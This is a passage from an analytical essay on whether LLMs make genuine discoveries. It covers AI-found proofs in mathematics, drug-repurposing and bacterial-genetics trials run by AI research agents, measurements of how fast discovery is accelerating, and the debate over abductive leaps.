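The unit distance proof is largely a recombination of known ideas, but it is still a new solution to an eighty-year-old question. LeCun's claim would therefore still be wrong if he said that LLMs merely recombine what they have read, rather than retrieve it. Patel's original challenge also asked for recombination.

There is also evidence that the models did not take finished proofs from their training data. After OpenAI's August announcement, Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Fable model with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day, and he thought the two models had found essentially the same argument in only one case, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how, after OpenAI's disproof, a team of agents running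 Gemini 3.1 Pro offline arrived at the central idea of the unit distance construction over 15 rounds of exploration. However, choosing a problem that another model has just solved is a considerable hint.

Dismissing a result with "merely" also requires a standard that human mathematics would pass. Gowers proposed one in his comments on the unit distance proof. He suggested that a proof's difficulty is roughly the length of the shortest sequence of hints an expert would need to complete it herself, with extra weight for surprising hints. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one, which Sawin suggested, would be to try fields of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short. He thought that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would need a list quite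 a bit longer, because it relied on several ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

On this measure, recombining and inventing differ in degree, and the question is how far LLMs have moved from one toward the other. Gowers was relieved in May that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. In August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he observed that almost all the most famous problems solved by LLMs had been solved with counterexamples, but he also showed that it is hard to define what counts as one. For example, Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. One could describe this as finding a counterexample to the statement that there are arbitrarily large exceptions, though no mathematician would describe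 it that way.

Leech and colleagues classed 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21%, as counterexamples, which does not support the idea that LLMs are mainly good at finding them. Several of the best-known AI results are counterexamples, including the unit distance result, but the Riemann proof is not.

Gowers had also argued in August that if LLMs were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would already have led to many more results. The October release came eight weeks later. Its zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like recombination, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular prime factors. Even if this is recombination, specialists had not thought it possible. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari as saying that no one had imagined proving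 such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Part of LeCun's argument still holds. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof, pointed out that people in his field work on long programmes, and that its well-known problems usually need new theory rather than a clever argument. Bloom noted that the unit distance proof brought no powerful new geometric tools. The new ideas that mathematicians have worked through so far are closer in size to a construction or a lemma than to a theory. Such ideas can still lead to further results. Bloom and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

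### Human guidance and failed attempts

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus objects that people have misread the Riemann result. He points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the model for months, and he doubts that current AI could have produced the result alone. He adds that the work relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which people had built over years.

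The guidance is a good reason not to credit Claude alone with the Riemann proof, but that reason does not apply to the unit distance problem. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) names Lijie Chen as the person who used the model, and Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people helped improve the exposition afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a benchmark of 50 open problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from the AI. It refused to count one solution because the human collaborators could not separate their reasoning from the model's. The Riemann proof might fail that test too, but in *About FrontierMath* (2026) Epoch gives the unit distance result as an example of a significant autonomous contribution.

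Another complaint concerns what the companies leave out. The day after the October release, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or the system's architecture and failure rate. Leech and colleagues soon gave a rough estimate of the failure rate. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and made at least partial progress on about 9% of them, using an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts. Similarly, OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, and the $2,000 bill does not include those attempts.

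These omissions make it hard to judge how good the models are, and Wood is right that the public rarely hears when an AI offers a wrong proof. But the omissions matter much less to whether the successful proofs are new. A model that solves only one problem in ten has still solved that problem, and a 199-page proof about the zeta function is too long to be a lucky guess.

### Proofs that nobody yet understands

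The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that a proof becomes accepted through a social process in which people read it, criticise it and reuse its ideas. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this to OpenAI's October release and conclude that an argument no human can read "fails to function as a proof at all". They also report a milder view from Terence Tao, who suggested that month that traditional mathematics had put too much weight on solving problems and too little on explaining and absorbing the solutions. He warned that releasing undigested machine solutions discourages people from looking for more illuminating ones.

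The Riemann proof fits their complaint better than any other. Rubinstein's working guide to it is 265 pages long and still relies on the Lean code for thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Mathematicians soon shortened the unit distance proof to a few pages, however, and Shankar called it very "human". There is reason to expect the same of many other proofs. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had no doubt mathematicians could do new things with the "clever new ideas" in the October papers once they understood them.

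DeMillo and Lipton have a serious point about what mathematics is for, but it does not support LeCun's claim. If Claude had retrieved its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone would already have written that proof and could presumably explain it. Even when a famous human proof is available to copy, LLMs do not simply reproduce it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* with human ones. In the results DeMillo and Lipton cited, the AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and the pattern held across different models.

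## Do the discoveries extend to experimental science and to choosing questions?

A computer can check a formal proof, but checking an idea about a disease means growing cells, treating patients and waiting, sometimes for years. Neuroskeptic (2026), a neuroscientist, points out in the post *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that Claude could use Lean to discard false steps on the way to the Riemann proof, whereas an experimenter can never be perfectly confident in the data. The post adds that a lack of proofs almost never holds biology back. The mathematical results therefore leave open whether LLMs can make discoveries in a laboratory. They also leave open whether LLMs can ask the right question, which LeCun called the hardest part of research, because people had posed the famous problems.

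### Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025, a month before LeCun's podcast. It consists of several agents that all run on the LLM Gemini but have different instructions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work together. A scientist types in a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain cancer, and a supervisor agent divides up the work. One agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by staging debates. Another criticises them and searches the web for reasons to reject them. A third compares the hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, the score used in chess, which rises with each win and falls with each loss. A fourth revises the hypotheses, and lessons from the comparisons feed into the next round.

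The loop resembles AlphaEvolve's, except that an LLM rates the hypotheses in place of the verifier. Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system used more computation, but this only shows that Gemini rated the later hypotheses higher. Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 problems the experts had set. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, though random ranking would give 2.5. The experts scored its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Those scores are respectable, but the trial was very small, and the laboratory tests are better evidence.

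In one test, the co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and experts chose which to try. Several drugs and combinations killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses that would be realistic in patients. But many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish never become treatments, and Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) notes that the candidates still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

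Another test concerned liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver with few treatments. Scientists asked the co-scientist for new epigenetic targets, meaning parts of the machinery that switches genes on and off. Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, then tested 14 drugs on tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. The co-scientist had suggested three of them, and two of those significantly reduced the scarring. *Advanced Science* published a peer-reviewed version by Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) that September. The result is encouraging, but three drugs is a tiny sample, and people had already chosen to look at epigenetics.

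### The bacterial test

The best-known test was about how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which are found in bacterial chromosomes, spread between species of bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a protein shell that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to the host. The tail largely determines which species a phage can infect. cf-PICIs can build their own shells but need a phage's tail to get into a new cell. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues wanted to know why the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species.

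Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that it can take decades to find out whether an AI's hypothesis is right. They therefore tested the co-scientist on a question that Penadés's group had already answered through years of experiments but had not yet published. The co-scientist's top hypothesis, that cf-PICIs attach themselves to the tails of various phages and so reach a wider range of hosts, matched the group's finding. The system produced it in days, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. The journal *Cell* has since published both the experimental work and the account of the AI test.

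The answer was closer to the existing literature than this suggests. In 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper on how these elements steal phage tails, and the researchers gave that paper to the co-scientist. New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* quotes Penadés as saying, "Everything was already published, but in different bits". The group had not realised in 2023 that the elements could also use tails from outside the cell they were in, and so could use tails from phages of other species.

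LeCun's word "retrieval" doesn't fit this result well, because no document contained the answer, and the researchers who had published the most relevant paper needed years to take the next step. But the step was short, and someone had helped the co-scientist by choosing a question that had a good answer and supplying the paper that came closest to it. With that help, it made roughly the kind of connection between published facts that Dwarkesh Patel had asked for.

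The co-scientist also offered four other explanations. In remarks quoted in the forum thread *sparks of original thought*, Penadés said that all of them made sense and that one was new to his group, which was now working on it. That hypothesis is more interesting than the one that matched, because nobody already had an unpublished answer to it. It is also the closest these trials came to specialists taking up a line of research because an AI suggested it, although the AI was answering a question that people had asked.

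### Robin and an eye disease

Robin, a system from the San Francisco research laboratory FutureHouse, does more of the research cycle. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that act on it. An LLM judge compared these proposals in pairs and ranked one highest, which was to boost phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows and breaks down debris.

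Robin then read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs, which it ranked in the same way. The researchers tested five of the highest-ranked candidates on human cells and gave the raw data to Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent. Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme rho kinase, increased phagocytosis. Robin recommended measuring which genes the compound switched on. The researchers did this, and Finch found that a gene for a pump that clears fats out of cells had become three times as active. Robin also proposed a second batch of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

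Estimates of ripasudil's effect depended on who analysed the data. Finch calculated that the drug had increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues explain that analysing such data involves judgements, such as which cells to count, and that Finch can reach different results from the same data on different runs. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports a later Finch estimate of 1.89-fold, close to the human figure. A person had to notice the discrepancy, whereas when a system proves theorems in Lean, Lean rejects any incorrect proof.

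As with the bacteria, much of the idea had already been published. When Ghareeb and colleagues traced the suggestion of Y-27632, they found a single earlier paper showing that it improved phagocytosis in cells from human donors. The step from that result to a rho kinase blocker that is already safe to put in the eye is sensible pharmacology. The researchers acknowledged in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of them, Andrew White, welcomed complaints that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because such complaints meant that people believed it.

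*Nature* published the Robin and co-scientist papers on the same day in May 2026. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say in an update to their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that the work by then included tests in primary human retinal cells, which are closer to the real eye than a laboratory cell line. Robin had also proposed a less obvious candidate, an experimental drug called KL001 that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody had given KL001 to people or, as far as the team knew, suggested this mechanism for increasing phagocytosis. This makes KL001 a better case for originality than ripasudil. But the published tests of both drugs were on cells, so whether either helps patients is unknown.

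The co-scientist has also been used outside medicine. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues at Google connected it to a partly automated reactor that builds up thin films from hot gases. The co-scientist chose safe starting chemicals for making MXenes, a family of materials only a few atoms thick, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to an MXene. This is some way short of a new material with a known use, but the LLM's plan was tested in a physical experiment.

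LeCun told Kantrowitz that LLMs can't invent new things, and he made no exception for small ones. Ripasudil for macular degeneration and the liver drugs were new proposals that held up in their first experiments, so they count against the claim as he worded it. They are much more modest than the mathematical discoveries, though, and none of the drugs has yet been shown to work in patients with the disease it was proposed for.

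### Where discovery has sped up

If LLMs were making discoveries in large numbers, the overall pace of discovery should have increased. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked for this in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). It plotted public records of discoveries over time, whether or not anybody credited an AI, and looked for a steeper slope from about January 2026.

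The clearest change was in finding security flaws in software. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. For the file-transfer program cURL, the total rose from 9 to 36 in less than half a year. The number of recorded flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly, so the extra discoveries may be less important on average.

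METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server doubled between January and July, but a paper is not necessarily a discovery. The note also predates the autumn's results, including the Riemann proof. In optimisation, where the aim is to make an algorithm faster or more efficient, METR examined seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration in any. This was surprising because AlphaEvolve and similar systems do this sort of work. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret.

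The note has no data series for laboratory science. METR observes that most scientists' work cannot be judged by a single number, and that fields with such a number usually also have an easy way to check results. That fits the security figures, because a researcher who suspects a flaw can often write an attack and see whether it works. But easy checking can't be the whole explanation, or the optimisation figures would have risen sharply too. METR's other possible explanations include how much people spend on running the models and how well each kind of problem suits LLMs.

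### Ideas, experiments and questions

Even in computer-based research, where experiments are relatively cheap, early studies of LLMs' research ideas were discouraging. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research proposals written by AI. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased the method of an existing paper, or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledging it. This directly supports LeCun, and it gives reason to be wary of studies in which reviewers rate ideas as novel without searching for their sources.

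Chenglei Si and colleagues tested how LLM research ideas fare when researchers carry them out. In an earlier study, experts had rated LLM ideas about language processing as more novel than human ones. In 2025 the team randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on one project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing the source of each idea. Scores fell significantly more for the LLM ideas than for the human ones, which erased the LLM ideas' lead.

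Both studies used models that are now about two years old, and on one part of research judgement the best models have since overtaken experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures only the last two, using eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, runs it and reports back. This continues until the participant has used 40 hours on a single AI chip or 120 hours have passed.

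Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, then measured how much computation a model needed to match the best human attempt at each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The tasks were new and had no solutions online, so the model could not have looked up the answers. It had to decide what to try next based on what had just happened, which is fairly close to the planning that LeCun said nobody knew how to get from an LLM except by regurgitation.

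But the tasks were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. A biologist who gets one result every three months doesn't have such quick feedback. The efficiency figure also measures only how quickly a model reaches a given score. Frontier models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months.

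*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice of problems. It froze the literature of a research area at the end of 2025, had LLM agents write proposals based on it, and compared these with the papers the area's researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human community. They had some trouble finding the directions in which the community was heading, and more trouble turning a direction into the concrete approaches that researchers went on to take. This is nearly the opposite of what LeCun's division of labour would suggest, since he thought the question was the hard part.

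Using the research community as the standard rewards agents for agreeing with it, since a proposal that researchers should have pursued but didn't would count as a failure. Thomas Wolf's "Einstein in a data center" might do badly on *IdeaTaste* for that reason. The study shows that LLMs are poor at anticipating good ordinary research. That is a reason to doubt that they are good at extraordinary research, but the study doesn't test this.

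### The leap to a new theory

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has argued that the extraordinary kind is beyond LLMs. His position paper, *LLMs can't jump*, which he presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, starts from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. If you know that every bean in a bag is white, you can deduce that the next one you draw will be white. If you draw a hundred beans from a bag and all are white, you can infer by induction that the rest probably are too. If you find white beans on a table beside a bag that you know holds only white ones, you may guess that they came from it. This is abduction, a guess at something that would explain what you see.

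*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes Zahavy's argument that LLMs have mastered induction, are rapidly mastering deduction, and lack any mechanism for abduction, by which he means producing the axioms that deduction starts from. His example is general relativity. Einstein imagined that a person in free fall would feel no weight, and arrived at the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small enough region. He had little data pointing to this principle, and he could not deduce it from existing theory because it would be a premise of the new theory. Zahavy concludes that Einstein reached it by simulating a bodily sensation, and that an AI would need to do something similar. IT之家 linked this to LeCun's view that AI must learn to understand the physical world,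 and reported that Zahavy's remedy is to let AI systems run simulations in virtual environments, an approach close to a world model.

The obvious difficulty is that many great ideas owe nothing to the body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 explained the light given off by hot objects by assuming that energy comes in packets of size

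E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. Nobody has ever felt a quantum. Balani and Panda also cite two other critics of Zahavy, Zheng-Xin and Farmer, who point to routes to general relativity that do not depend on imagining a fall.

Balani and Panda nevertheless agree with Zahavy that LLMs can't make the leap. They think that a reasoner must face some physical consequence for being wrong before it will give up a cherished assumption, and that a model whose weights stay fixed while it runs faces none. It's not clear why the consequence has to be physical. A system such as Robin can change its next proposal when an experiment gives a bad result, and the model behind the unit distance result dropped an assumption that had hindered specialists for decades.

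*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tried to study the dispute experimentally. It divides the leap into four steps and tests the first two, which amount to abandoning the usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out and finding a correct one instead. Several models could do both. This counts against the idea that LLMs can only give the answers most common in their training data. But the experimenters supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which conditions a theory of gravity should satisfy.

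Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Current LLMs can't be tested this way because their training data includes thousands of accounts of the theory. If a model with a 1911 cutoff passed, retrieval could not explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of a modern LLM's training data, and a model trained on so little might fail at many easier tasks. The developers would also have to exclude all later text, including prefaces and footnotes added to older works and scans labeled with the wrong date.

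The training cutoff matters too. Einstein had the idea about free fall in 1907 and published the equivalence principle that same year, so the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff would already include the step that Zahavy considers impossible for an LLM. Testing his claim would require a cutoff of 1906. The 1911 model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, itself a great leap, and then find the equations.
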